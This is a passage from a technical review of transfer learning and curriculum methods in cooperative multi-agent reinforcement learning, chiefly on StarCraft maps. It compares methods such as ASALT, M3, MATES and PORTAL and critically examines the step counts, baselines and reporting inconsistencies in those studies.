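*M3* (Meng, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings only for the first phase, then lets the team practise on the target. Its network compresses each agent's history of observations and actions into a code with two parts, one shared by all agents and one specific to the agent. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the shared part combined with a description of the map. It also learns to rebuild the recording after replacing the shared part with the nearest entry in a learned dictionary, which encourages it to reuse the same entries across maps. The trained network then becomes the starting policy for MAPPO.

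They report the average reward before any online practice, on SMAC's scale of 0 to 20, and the number of steps to reach a reward of 18. The threshold is the same for every method, rather than based on each method's own final score, so the step counts are comparable. Most of their comparisons fine-tune on a map that was already in the recordings, so those comparisons don't test transfer to a new map. For two targets, though, they left the map out of pretraining. Their other experiments include MAPPO trained from scratch on the same maps, so its training times can be compared with those for fine-tuning. These experiments also allow an estimate of how much training the source experts needed, which the last column gives as the total time MAPPO takes to reach 18 on the four source maps.

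| Target map | Reward before practice | Steps to 18, pretrained | Steps to 18, from scratch | Practice behind the source experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_4z | 15.3 | 0.46M | 1.0M | at least about 0.95M |
| MMM2 | 12.5 | 1.3M | 12M | at least about 4.2M |

In the weak sense, which leaves out source practice, pretraining made learning about twice as fast on 3s_vs_4z and nine times as fast on MMM2. With source practice included, 3s_vs_4z took about 1.4M steps against 1.0M from scratch, so transfer would save steps only from a second target of the same kind. MMM2 took about 5.5M against 12M, so transfer saved steps on the first target. These totals understate the source practice, since the experts kept training past 18 and then had to produce the recordings. The from-scratch figure for MMM2 is also uncertain, with a spread of 5M steps over ten seeds. Even so, this is some of the better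 evidence that transfer to a single hard map can save steps overall. MMM2 takes many steps to learn from scratch, and one of the source maps, MMM, has the same unit types.

Including MMM2 in the recordings did not speed up learning on that map: the version with MMM2 recordings needed 1.5M steps to reach 18 points, slightly more than the version without them. But on 3s_vs_4z, the version with recordings of the map started at the full 20 points and needed no further training.

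Pretraining can also slow a team down. MADT, an older method that fits different maps into one network by zero-padding, was pretrained on the same recordings. On 3s_vs_5z it needed 2.6M steps to reach 18, while MAPPO trained from scratch needed 1.1M. MADT's pretraining data included this map, so unfamiliarity with the map cannot explain the slowdown.

*MA-FPPO* (2026) uses a stricter control for the network. It pretrains policies on recordings, using a policy design that generates actions by transforming random noise. It then compares fine-tuning with a run that has the same policy design and online algorithm but random starting weights, which isolates the effect of pretraining. The comparison counts environment steps during online learning, and the paper states that this excludes the resources used for the recordings and pretraining. On 3m and 2s3z, fine-tuning brought the win rate close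 to its maximum even with lower-quality recordings, which is useful when there is no expert to record.

### Fixed-size inputs and copied policies

Besides attention, another way to load one policy on several maps is to represent observations as images of constant size. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Transfer Reinforcement Learning via Scenario Independent Representation*, Nipu, Liu and Harris (2024) give each agent a grid of 37 by 37 cells centred on itself, with positive values for allies and negative values for enemies. A second grid, 64 by 64, summarises the whole battlefield, and each unit's influence on it depends on its health and fades with distance. Both grids stay the same size whether there are three Marines or twenty-five. A single action, "attack the closest enemy", replaces the variable list of attack actions.

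They took the best policy from 31 runs on each source map and trained it for 2,000 battles on each target, again with 31 seeds. The table shows the average reward per battle, out of a maximum of 20.

| Target | From scratch | From 3m | From 8m | From 25m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 12.37 | – | 13.57 | 14.84 |
| 8m | 11.74 | 17.06 | – | 12.68 |
| 25m | 8.32 | 11.35 | 11.76 | – |
| 2s3z | 8.03 | 11.13 | 11.10 | – |

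Transfer helped in all eight pairs, by 8% to 45%. On 8m, the policy transferred from 3m did badly at first and overtook the one trained from scratch only after about 1,000 battles, so an experiment half as long might have shown transfer doing worse.

However, the teams trained from scratch were weak. A battle on 3m lasts at most 60 steps, so 2,000 battles are at most 120,000 steps, whereas MAPPO needed about 400,000 steps to reach a reward of 18 on 3m in the M3 experiments. The table therefore compares teams early in learning, when a head start makes the most difference. Average reward includes points for damage and kills, so a reward of 12 does not mean that the team wins 60% of its battles. Choosing the best of 31 source runs used 62,000 battles to prepare for 2,000 on the target. The "closest enemy" action also limits how well any policy in this format can play, in either arm, because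 a team can no longer choose to finish off a wounded enemy standing slightly further away.

Copying is simpler still when every agent has its own network and only the team's size changes. The last section described the unchanged copies in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes*. In another experiment, the researchers gave every member of a three-agent or five-agent team its own copy of the best policy from a team of four, then resumed training. These teams consistently beat teams trained from scratch and needed up to 90% fewer episodes. The improvement was larger in total reward than in the number of objects collected, which the paper attributes to better avoidance of collisions between agents. Further training can also restore some of the variety that copying removes, because each agent can learn separately.

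If the 90% saving applies to the five-agent team, the source run and retraining together take 35,000 episodes, compared with 50,000 from scratch, so transfer saves episodes even with only one target. Transfer to the three-agent team alone could not save as many episodes as the source run takes.

For methods like QMIX, which learn action values, the mixing network has to be transferred along with the agents' networks. In *Investigating transferability in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Artaud, Pina and colleagues (2025) at Loughborough University transfer knowledge between the agents' networks and, in a special case, move the centralised function to a new task without changing what it computes. For example, if a mixing network for three agents is extended to five and the two new agents start with a weight of zero, the team value is unchanged at first, and training can then raise their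 weights. A mixing network with random weights would give the experienced agents misleading signals from the first update. Artaud and colleagues present their approach as a promising way to cut training time, and note that most current methods still train from scratch on each new task. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, Artaud attributes the difficulty of transfer to how the system represents the state, how it represents actions, and the algorithm that trains the team centrally.

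### What the old weights contribute

Across MATTAR, M3 and the fixed-size grids, the best-supported result is that on a new map with the same scripted enemy, a fine-tuned team is usually ahead of a team trained from scratch after the same number of steps on that map, at least for the first one or two million steps. The experiments show much less about final performance, because several stop while the team trained from scratch may still be improving.

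These experiments also don't establish that the team transferred anything specific to the source map, because none of them includes a control team pretrained on a deliberately unrelated task. The closest comparison is in the 2s3z row of Nipu and colleagues' table. Policies pretrained on 3m and 8m raised the reward on 2s3z by almost the same amount, 38.6% and 38.2%, although both had trained only with Marines and 2s3z has none. Both sources may have taught general skills that any battle would teach, such as approaching the enemy and shooting.

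Fine-tuning can also undo what the policy learned in source training. When Meng and colleagues removed the part of their method that keeps the policy close to the one in the recordings, the average reward fell during online practice. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported a similar problem in *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Shared Layers Are Universal Cognition of Multi-Agent Coordination*. For the new map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, they combined new input layers with decision layers trained on three other maps. The network learned more slowly and reached a lower final win rate when the decision layers kept training than when they were held fixed. The researchers attribute this to the untrained input layers, which produce large errors in the first updates. These errors change the layers nearest the output the most, and those are the layers worth keeping.

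## Experiments that keep the trained policy frozen and learn around it

Wang and colleagues froze only the old decision layers. Other researchers freeze the whole source network and train only new parts that take input from it or provide input to it. Training then cannot damage the old skills, but those skills can still hurt performance on the new map. Some of these experiments measured this negative transfer between StarCraft maps directly.

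### Reading a frozen network from the side

Lateral transfer goes back to *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), the method that Nath and colleagues tested as ProgNet. For each new task it adds a new network, called a column, with random weights, and freezes all the earlier columns. The new column learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but each of its layers also receives the output of the layer below in every frozen column. If hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the output of layer i in column k, then

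hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f( Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ Uᵢ⁽ᵏ﹕ʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾ ), summed over all j < k,

where f is a simple non-linear function. W holds the new column's own weights, and U holds the lateral weights, which set how much the column takes from frozen column j. Training changes W and U only. Suppose one unit in a network trained on 3m responds to nearly dead enemies. The new column can pick up that signal through a few entries in U, without having to learn to detect it.

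The new column starts from random weights, so it has no jumpstart. It also has no confident preference for wrong actions, which, according to the theory of starting policies, is the kind of bad start that takes a lot of training to overcome.

Papers disagree about whether a new column can ignore a useless source. According to *Progressive Neural Networks*, a new column can reuse, modify or ignore old features. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) argues that the new column has to absorb features from every earlier one, and that unrelated features act as noise, which can slow learning or push final performance below that of training without them. Both may be right. Training can shrink U to zero, but U has 4,096 entries for each source between two layers of 64 units, and these feed the new column irrelevant signals until they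 shrink.

The robot method therefore multiplies each source's contribution to a layer by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, so lowering that one number can block the source. It also passes the signal through a narrow layer of r units, which reduces the number of lateral weights between layers of width d from d² to 2rd. With d = 64 and r = 4, the number falls from 4,096 to 512.

### ASALT: adapters for observations and states

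A frozen StarCraft policy has the additional problem that its inputs don't fit the new map. ASALT, the method of Akula and colleagues, deals with this by adding trainable adapters:

1. MAPPO trains a team on the source map, and ASALT then freezes its policies and critic.
2. On the target map, an observation adapter converts each agent's observation into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both maps.
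3. A state adapter does the same for the global state, so that the old critic's knowledge is usable too.
4. A new policy and critic learn the target map with the help of the frozen ones, while the adapters train alongside them.

To transfer from 3m to 8m, ASALT used three source policies (presumably one per Marine), each with its own observation adapter, and one source critic with a state adapter. According to Akula and colleagues, the observation adapters transfer individual skill and the state adapter coordination, which only the global state captures.

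The new agents learned much faster when the adapters were trained together with them. In a variant, the experimenters first trained the adapters on play from both maps, then fixed them while the new agents learned. In the transfer from 3m to 8m, this variant took 316,000 steps, compared with 72,000 for joint training and 510,000 for training from scratch.

The table compares ASALT with MAPPO trained from scratch, using averages over ten seeds. Each step count is the number of steps a method needed to reach 80% of its own final win rate.

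| Source → target | Steps, ASALT | Steps, scratch | Final wins, ASALT | Final wins, scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m → 8m | 0.054M | 0.51M | 82% | 80% |
| 8m → 3m | 0.047M | 0.48M | 94% | 96% |
| 3m → 10m_vs_11m | 0.38M | 1.25M | 80% | 77% |
| 3s_vs_3z → 3s_vs_4z | 0.062M | 0.37M | 95% | 95% |
| 3s_vs_3z → 3s_vs_5z | 0.089M | 0.42M | 96% | 96% |
| 8m → 8m_vs_9m | 0.99M | 5.84M | 96% | 94% |
| 10m_vs_11m → corridor | 2.89M | 8.87M | 89% | 89% |

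ASALT needed between a third and a tenth of the steps and reached nearly the same final win rate, so the gain is in speed. Because the win rates were so close, basing the threshold on each method's own final score has little effect on the comparison.

The saving looks much smaller in hours than in steps. From 3m to 8m, ASALT converged in 27 hours and training from scratch in 49, so ASALT was 1.8 times faster, compared with more than nine times when measured in steps. The two figures differ partly because convergence comes later than reaching 80% of the final score, and partly because each step takes longer when several networks have to run. Without the state adapter, the same transfer took 24 hours and ended with a slightly higher win rate. Akula and colleagues suggest that a critic trained on battles with three units per side is of limited use with eight. They still found that the state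 adapter made early learning faster and more stable, but the simpler version seems the better choice for this pair.

The step counts in the table also exclude the source team's training. Training on 3m from scratch takes about 0.48M steps just to reach 80% of the final win rate, and transfer to 8m saves about 0.46M. Training a team on 3m only to help with 8m would therefore take slightly more steps than it saves, and a net saving would require a second target of the same kind.

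The team trained from scratch on 8m may be a weak baseline. It won 80% of its battles, while the team trained from scratch on 8m_vs_9m won 94%, even though that map is harder because the same eight Marines face one more enemy. The runs on 8m probably stopped too early or used poor settings.

Akula and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary policies on three of these pairs, which saved 22% of the steps on 3s_vs_4z, 6% on 3s_vs_5z and 7% on 8m_vs_9m. The final win rates were three to five percentage points below those from scratch. These savings are far smaller than the gains from fine-tuning in the MATTAR and M3 experiments, which pretrained on several maps with networks designed for transfer. In standard SMAC, the two maps in each pair have observations of different sizes, although Akula and colleagues class them as equal. The fine-tuned network therefore probably relied on padding, which would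 have left the weights for the extra enemy untrained.

ASALT also learned faster than MAPPO in simulated football. It took 38M steps to move from five-a-side to eleven-a-side, while MAPPO took 77M. It took 11M steps to move from a drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper to a five-a-side match, while MAPPO took 40M. Transfer was also faster in simple two-dimensional games, but the reported units are doubtful. In a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, moving from two landmarks to five reportedly took 324 environment steps, compared with 2,145 from scratch. An episode of this game usually lasts 25 steps, so 324 steps would be only about 13 episodes. The figures are more likely to be numbers of episodes.

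### Maps on which transfer did harm

Akula and colleagues chose some pairs because they expected the old tactics to conflict with the new ones. The harder of these pairs moves a team from 10m_vs_11m to corridor. On the source map, ten Marines shoot at eleven enemy Marines from a distance. On corridor, six Zealots face 24 small, fast Zerglings. Both kinds of unit fight at close quarters, and the Zealots do best if they block a narrow passage so that only a few Zerglings can reach them at once. Little of the positioning learned on the source map should help.

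| Method on corridor | Steps to 80% of own final win rate | Final win rate | Win rate at the 80% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASALT | 2.89M | 89% | 71% |
| MAPPO from scratch | 8.87M | 89% | 71% |
| DANN | 7.87M | 77% | 62% |
| CycleGAN | 9.21M | 76% | 61% |
| CORAL | 9.24M | 75% | 60% |
| LA-QTransformer | 11.81M | 71% | 57% |

LA-QTransformer, the strongest rival on most other pairs, took a third more steps than the team trained from scratch and finished with a win rate 18 points lower. With a standard deviation of four or five points over ten seeds, chance can't explain that gap. The step counts understate the harm because they are measured to different win rates. LA-QTransformer needed 11.81M steps to reach 57%, while the scratch team reached 71% in 8.87M. For the same reason, DANN looks 11% faster than training from scratch, although it finished 12 points behind.

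*Cooperative Multi-Agent Transfer Learning with Level-Adaptive Credit Assignment* (2021) presents LA-QTransformer, a network that computes a series of "coordination patterns", each built from the previous one. It then either selects one pattern for each agent or blends them all, which is meant to let a team find a suitable level of coordination on a new map. Selecting among patterns learned with Marines may not help much if none of them suits six Zealots in a passage.

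But the comparison doesn't prove that the old training caused the delay, because the algorithms also differ. LA-QTransformer learns action values, as QMIX does, and the scratch baseline is MAPPO. If LA-QTransformer also learns corridor slowly from random weights, some or all of the gap comes from the algorithm. Training LA-QTransformer from scratch would show whether it does.

DANN, CORAL and CycleGAN are domain adaptation methods, designed to make data from two sources look alike so that one network can handle both. They were not designed for teams, so the experimenters extended them by pairing each agent on the new map with the most similar agent on the old one, judging similarity from play under a random policy. These methods produced the largest relative slowdown in the whole set of experiments, on a pair of maps that should have suited transfer because every unit is a Marine. From 3m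 to 10m_vs_11m, CycleGAN took 5.1M steps, compared with 1.25M for training from scratch and 0.38M for ASALT. Whether transfer speeds up or slows down learning therefore depends on how the old knowledge enters the new network, as well as on the pair of maps.

Some of the published ASALT figures contradict one another, and one contradiction affects the evidence on negative transfer:

- The scratch baseline for 3s5z_vs_3s6z is 5.84 × 10⁶ steps in one table and 5.84 × 10⁵ in another. The larger unit is more plausible, since the team that Qin and colleagues trained on that map alone won only about 5% of its battles after 2M samples.
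- The same 5.84 × 10⁶, with the same spread, is also the baseline for 8m_vs_9m. At least one of the two is probably a copying error, which would affect the 7% saving from fine-tuning on that map.
- From 3m to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, LA-QTransformer is faster than scratch in one table (4.17 against 5.84) and slower in the other (6.92 against 5.84). Its final win rate is 62% in the first and 46% in the second. A misprinted unit can't explain a change of sign.
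- ASALT's result from 3m to 8m is 54,000 steps in the main comparison and 72,000 in the test of joint training.

The last of these hardly matters, because either number is far below 510,000. The reversal for LA-QTransformer matters more, and it leaves corridor as the only pair where that method is consistently reported to do worse than training from scratch. The reported spreads are also surprisingly small. The team trained from scratch on corridor took 8.87M steps, with a standard deviation of 10,000 steps, or about 0.1%, over ten seeds. Independent runs on a hard StarCraft map rarely agree that closely. On MMM2, for example, Meng and colleagues found a spread of 5M steps around 12M.

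ASALT's success on corridor is also odd, because the map was chosen so that the source tactics would not fit. The adapters may have transferred only general knowledge, such as the value of killing enemies and staying alive. Some of the gain may also come from the extra networks rather than the earlier training. Running ASALT with randomly initialised source networks would separate these explanations.

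For mismatched teams, *GCT-MARL* (Animesh, Perepu and Dey, 2026) uses a network that represents the units as a graph in several versions, or "views". The network learns by contrast, pulling related representations together and pushing unrelated ones apart. To transfer, it adds an alignment loss that penalizes differences between source and target representations, with a separate weight for each view that adapts during training. These weights could serve the same purpose as the gates in the robot method if they shrink for views that don't transfer. The paper reports much faster convergence than training from scratch, both when the team changes size within one StarCraft faction and when it changes faction or mixes unit types. It also chains its two-phase procedure over a series of tasks.

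### Adapting the inputs of a single-agent policy

A team's knowledge doesn't have to come from another team. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *MATES*, train one agent alone, freeze its policy, and teach it to work among others by changing what it receives as input. Let o be what an agent observes when alone and N the extra information about its neighbours. A small trainable adapter C turns the pair into a modified observation in the old format, and the frozen policy chooses the action:

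π(a | o, N) = π_solo(a | C(o, N)).

During training, the gradient passes back through the frozen single-agent policy to the adapter, which learns to produce inputs that make the policy act well around other agents. In a pathfinding task, for example, the adapter could learn to make an approaching robot look like a wall, so that the policy steers around it. The critic also has its own adapter in front of a frozen network, and optionally a trainable final layer.

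Abboud and Gal tested MATES on POGEMA with 64 robots and on two continuous tasks with eight agents each. In Navigation, each agent must reach its own goal without collisions, and in Discovery, the agents must find and cover targets that keep reappearing. MATES trained between 3.5% and 7.3% as many weights as full training. On POGEMA, it trained 8,931 out of 121,542 weights, and all but 1,186 of those were in the critic's final layer.

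Training fewer weights does not reduce compute proportionally, because every step still runs the full frozen network forwards and backwards, and the simulator does just as much work. The learning curves are a better guide to training cost because they show solo pretraining followed by multi-agent training, so the source steps are visible. Abboud and Gal state in their abstract that MATES consistently outperforms training from scratch, but their results section says that it is competitive with training from scratch and with full fine-tuning, and that no baseline is best throughout. The confidence intervals are computed over 30 test episodes, so they capture chance variation in those episodes but not differences between training runs.

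The ablations are the most useful part of the study because they include the kind of control that the ASALT comparison lacks. One ablation replaced the pretrained solo network with a frozen random one and trained the adapter in front of it. This recovered some performance in a few settings, but it never came close to MATES and fell towards random play as teams grew. An adapter trained alone as a policy also did worse than MATES. The solo policy without an adapter completed the tasks but did worse as the number of agents increased. So the pretrained weights contribute something that random weights do not, and adapting to neighbours also helps.

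MATES requires a task that one agent can do alone. Pathfinding qualifies, and an open Overcooked kitchen probably does too, but a divided kitchen has no solo version to learn from. The adapter is also limited to behaviour that the frozen policy would produce for some input.

### From one player to two

Saadat and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer*, tried a simpler form of partial freezing on Atari games. They trained a network on the single-player version of each game for 10M steps, using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. They then copied all the weights into a network for the two-player version, froze the first two layers, and trained the rest for 20,000 episodes of self-play. The opponent was a copy of the learning player, updated every 50,000 steps. They also trained a network with the same structure from scratch for the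 same number of episodes, and ran each method with five seeds.

The transferred networks took 27% less time to train, about 12 hours instead of 17. They had fewer weights to update, which reduced the computation per episode, so training would have been faster even if the old weights were useless. The 27% saving also excludes pretraining, which at 10M steps is at least two and a half times as long as the two-player phase.

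The transferred agents' lead in reward varied by game. Saadat and Zhao scaled the rewards over the last 100 episodes to a range from 0 to 1, and the transferred agents led by about 0.65 on Double Dunk, 0.52 on Tennis and 0.47 on Space Invaders. They led by 0.12 or less on both versions of the maze game Entombed and were 0.08 behind on Pong. Transfer gave no consistent jumpstart. In the first episode on Tennis, the transferred agents averaged 2.2 and the untrained ones 4.0, though one episode per seed is mostly noise.

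For the competitive games, these rewards are hard to interpret because each agent plays against an earlier copy of itself. A reward of 2 on Tennis means that the agent beats a recent version of itself, and an excellent player would score about zero against an equally good copy. Matches between transferred and scratch agents would show directly which play better.

Saadat and Zhao also tried to predict where transfer would help. They measured how much each game's memory changes over time under random play, and found a correlation of 0.44 with the gain from transfer, or 0.71 without the outlier Surround. They reasonably call this a weak predictor. With ten games, a correlation of 0.44 could easily be chance, and the higher figure depends on dropping a game after seeing its result.

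### Reusing only some of the team

Agents with different jobs may not all benefit from old experience. *Selective Reincarnation* (Formanek, Shock and colleagues, 2023) tested every possible choice of which agents reuse it. The task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose six agents each control one joint, either the ankle, knee or hip of the back or front leg. A first team trained from scratch for 1M steps and saved its experience. New teams then learned the same task, with some agents drawing half of each training batch from the old data of the agent in the same position. After 200,000 steps, the experimenters removed the old data and trained the teams for another 50,000. Because the task didn't change and no network was frozen, the study gives evidence about which parts of a team's knowledge to reuse, but only indirect evidence about transfer to new maps.

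With six agents there are 2⁶ = 64 choices, each run with five seeds. The table gives the average return over training, a proxy for learning speed, for the best and the worst choice of each size.

| Agents given old data | Best choice | Average return | Worst choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 984 | – | 984 |
| 1 | back hip | 1,116 | front ankle | 900 |
| 2 | + front knee | 1,455 | front ankle and hip | 891 |
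| 3 | + front hip | 1,786 | back ankle and knee, front knee | 961 |
| 4 | + back knee | 2,153 | all except back hip and front knee | 1,186 |
| 5 | + back ankle | 2,370 | all except front knee | 1,594 |
| 6 | all | 2,149 | all | 2,149 |

For three agents, the best choice gave nearly twice the average return of the worst. The best choice at each size also contains the best choice one agent smaller, with the front ankle added last. If the choice of agents made no difference, this pattern would appear in about one experiment in 225, so it is probably real. The evidence that a poor choice is worse than using no old data is weaker. The lowest average, 891, is 9% below training from scratch, with standard errors of 48 and 27, but it is the worst of 15 pairs, so it partly reflects bad luck. The lead of five agents over six has a similar problem, because it comes from the best of six choices.

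The kind of old data also mattered. When all six agents learned from only the last fifth or so of the first team's experience, which was nearly all good play, they at first did no better than a team trained from scratch, and seemed to do worse, but overtook it sharply after about 125,000 steps. Data from the last two-fifths, which included mediocre play, helped from the beginning. Formanek and colleagues suggest that expert data covers situations a beginner never gets into, so the beginner can't use it until it has improved.

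Finding the best subset by trial took 80M steps (64 subsets, each trained with five seeds for 250,000 steps), compared with 1M for the original team. Formanek and colleagues leave open how to tell in advance which agents to help. Until someone can, the safe choice on this task is to reuse the data of all six agents, which gave the highest peak return and more than twice the average return of training from scratch.

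## Experiments on which tasks to train on first

In most of the experiments so far, researchers picked the source maps by hand, and the transfer to corridor showed that a badly matched source can hurt some methods. A curriculum replaces the single source with an ordered series of tasks that ends with the target, and each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Every stage before the target adds source steps, so a curriculum can do very well in the weak sense, which leaves out those steps, and still take more total steps than training from scratch.

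### Growing the team

The oldest approach for teams is to train on small teams first, then larger ones. In *From Few to More*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on StarCraft battles with five Immortals (heavily armoured ground units) per side, then ten, then fifteen. Their method, DyMA-CL, was tested with three ways of carrying knowledge from one stage to the next: replaying old battles alongside new ones, penalising the new policy for differing from the old ones, and loading the old weights. Loading the weights worked best. It required a network that accepts any number of units, which they built by encoding each visible unit separately and adding up the encodings.

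The experiment compared the curriculum with training only on the final task for the same total number of steps, a control that most transfer studies leave out. With independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns its own action values, the three stages took 1.5M, 3M and 3M steps. IQL trained for all 7.5M steps on the final fifteen-a-side battle won no battles. The curriculum therefore helped even when the earlier stages' training is counted, although the control seems to have used an ordinary network instead of the redesigned one. The task was also harder than standard SMAC, because agents had to aim at grid squares instead of choosing an enemy from a list. When the agents moved up to fifteen a side, their average reward showed a jumpstart that the win rate alone could hide.

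Evolutionary Population Curriculum (2020) doubles the team size at each stage. According to Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022) in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, it trains several sets of agents in parallel, recombines them, and keeps the best for the next stage. This selection helps because the strongest small team isn't necessarily the best starting point for a larger one.

Zhao and colleagues show that small teams can have the harder task, contrary to what both methods assume. In their version of the game Simple-Spread, agents try to cover eight landmarks and get a reward only when they cover at least four. Small teams rarely manage that, so a curriculum that grew the team step by step up to eight agents learned nothing, just like MAPPO from scratch. Drawing team sizes at random worked well, because the average team had about 11 agents and could find the reward by luck. In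 the XOR game with ten players, who must all make different picks, growing the team eventually worked and random sizes failed.

Since neither direction is always right, Zhao and colleagues let an algorithm choose the team size. A simple version favours sizes at which the team already earns a high return, then moves towards the target size once the return passes a threshold. The trouble is that a huge team in Simple-Spread succeeds even with random moves, so it has the highest return and nothing to learn. Their own method, SPMARL, therefore favours sizes with a large critic loss,

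LP = ½ E[(R − V(s))²],

where R is the return that the team actually collected and V(s) is what the critic predicted. A large error suggests that the policy is still changing at that size. SPMARL and the return-based version both learned all three test tasks, and SPMARL converged faster. The third task was a five-against-five SMACv2 battle with a reward only for winning or losing, on which MAPPO from scratch learned nothing. The curves show performance on the target throughout the curriculum, so practice at other team sizes counts against the method.

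Other researchers doubt that critics are reliable for choosing training tasks. *cMALC-D* describes value estimates as noisy and unstable in multi-agent settings, and has a language model design the curriculum instead. *Towards Skilled Population Curriculum* (2023) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option works best in each situation, so that the team can change size while keeping its skills.

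### Training parts of a team separately

In *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition*, Fosong, Rahman and colleagues (2024) first trained separate groups of agents on different parts of a team task. In football, for example, one group practises attacking drills while another practises defending. The groups then fine-tune as one team on the full match. An expert has to decide how to divide the task.

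This study avoids several weaknesses of the earlier experiments. Fosong and colleagues trained four separate sub-teams for each drill and combined them in all 16 pairings, so the results don't depend on one lucky source run. They also shifted the learning curves to the right by the number of steps spent on the drills, which makes the comparison a test of strong transfer.

Simply merging the sub-teams and continuing with IPPO gave mixed results:

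- In a two-dimensional football simulation, the merged teams solved the task in far fewer steps than any team trained from scratch.
- In Chainball, a small game in which four agents jointly move a ball along a chain of 11 positions, the merged teams ended above every scratch baseline but below the best possible return.
- In a divided Overcooked kitchen, IPPO and MAPPO learned nothing from scratch in any of 16 runs. The merged teams did learn, but QMIX from scratch did better.

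The Overcooked result would have looked like a clear success for transfer if the experiment had included only IPPO and MAPPO.

Fosong and colleagues traced the disappointing cases to two problems. In Chainball, the merged agents often settled on a poor equilibrium, like the two cooks who kept to their slow passing route in the earlier example. At the position next to the opponent's goal, the most likely joint action was not the best one in 54% of 48 runs. In 58% of those runs, the agents were stuck in an inferior Nash equilibrium. Random exploration made this worse because it pushes independent learners towards the equilibrium where a partner's mistakes do the least harm.

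In Overcooked, the problem was that agents forgot what they had learned. The full recipe begins with passing a tomato across the counter, which neither sub-team had practised and which earns no reward by itself. The cooks receive no reward until they find that step. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a small incentive to keep actions random, and with no reward to oppose it, the bonus gradually degrades the trained policies. The researchers periodically tested the agents on their earlier tasks during fine-tuning and found that their scores fell.

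Their remedy, MEDoE, treats each agent as an expert in some situations and a beginner in others. For each agent i, a classifier learns to distinguish observations from the agent's own drill from observations in the other drill. Its output Dᵢ, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the agent is on familiar ground, and it sets three training parameters:

- the randomness of the agent's actions, T = T₀ × β_T^(1−Dᵢ);
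- the entropy bonus, α = α₀ × β_α^(1−Dᵢ);
- the penalty for moving away from the old policy, κ = κ₀ × β_κ^(Dᵢ).

Each β is at least 1. If β_κ is 10, for instance, the penalty is ten times as strong for an agent in a familiar situation as for one in a new situation. Defenders near their own goal therefore keep playing as they did in their drills, so the attackers have predictable teammates while they learn something new.

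MEDoE solved Chainball and Overcooked in far fewer steps than every baseline, including QMIX, even counting the steps spent on drills. Penalising departures from the old policy everywhere, without the classifier, also helped, but less. In football, MEDoE was no better than plain merging, and varying the randomness of actions hurt performance. Fosong and colleagues suggest that extra randomness makes players dither instead of carrying out a different move from start to finish. They also observed that one skilful attacker could win matches almost alone, so the team had less to gain from keeping all its drilled skills.

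The method assumes that an old policy is good wherever the classifier classifies the situation as familiar. A new counter in a familiar kitchen would violate this assumption. All three environments were also fully observable, so StarCraft, which is partially observable, would be a harder test.

Language models could divide the task instead of an expert. Pantè and colleagues describe STAR-MARL (2026) as a method in which a language model generates a tree of sub-tasks from a known target task. *CRAFT* (2025) applies a similar idea to teams of robots, aiming to replace hand-specified curricula.

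### Picking the map most like the target

Another approach is to choose the next training map from a list of existing maps. In *PORTAL*, by Wu, Hao and colleagues, the team finishes training on one map and then plays a few battles on every remaining map. PORTAL keeps the maps on which the average reward is neither very low nor very high, then picks the one most similar to the final map.

To measure similarity, PORTAL converts observations from both maps into features of the same length and models each set of features as a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters. The distance between a candidate map i and the final map M is

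d = ½ Σₖ wₖ (μᵢᵏ − μ_Mᵏ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (μᵢᵏ − μ_Mᵏ),

where μᵏ is the centre of cluster k, wₖ its weight and C the covariance of the clusters. The idea is that a policy which encounters similar situations on two maps probably has to learn similar things on them. Measuring takes 10,000 steps per map, which is negligible beside the millions of steps for training.

In one experiment, the final map was 7m_vs_9m, a hard map with two more enemies than allies. The agents trained on 5m, then 5m_vs_6m, then one of four other maps before the final one. Training on 8m_vs_10m as the third map led to the highest final win rate. It also has two extra enemies, while 20m and 25m have balanced sides and much larger teams. Across three final maps, with three or four candidate source maps each, the win rate after transfer tended to rise with the measured similarity between source and final map. This suggests that similarity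 can predict the gain from transfer, though the evidence comes from few maps and three seeds per curve.

The curriculum's benefit depended just as much on the network. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of combining the features of the visible units, each with and without the curriculum. The table gives win rates on 7m_vs_9m after learning levelled off.

| How the network combines units | From scratch | After the curriculum |
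|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| Averages them | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Weights them by learned relevance | 21.9% | 55.9% |

The same well-chosen curriculum more than doubled the win rate with one network but barely changed it with the other two. Summing the codes worked best in the DyMA-CL experiments but transferred poorly here, possibly because the size of the sum changes with the number of units.

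PORTAL also beat DyMA-CL and two other methods for choosing tasks on all three series of maps. On two of those series, PORTAL and DyMA-CL selected the same maps in the same order, so the difference in their results there must come from how they transfer knowledge. Their choices can be compared only on the Marine series, where the last map before the target was 8m_vs_10m for PORTAL and 7m for DyMA-CL.

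### Scoring generated kitchens

PORTAL can only be used when the final map is known in advance. If the target could be any kitchen, the curriculum has to prepare the agents for all of them. Jha and colleagues sampled new kitchens at random, but a teacher algorithm could instead concentrate on the kitchens that agents learn most from.

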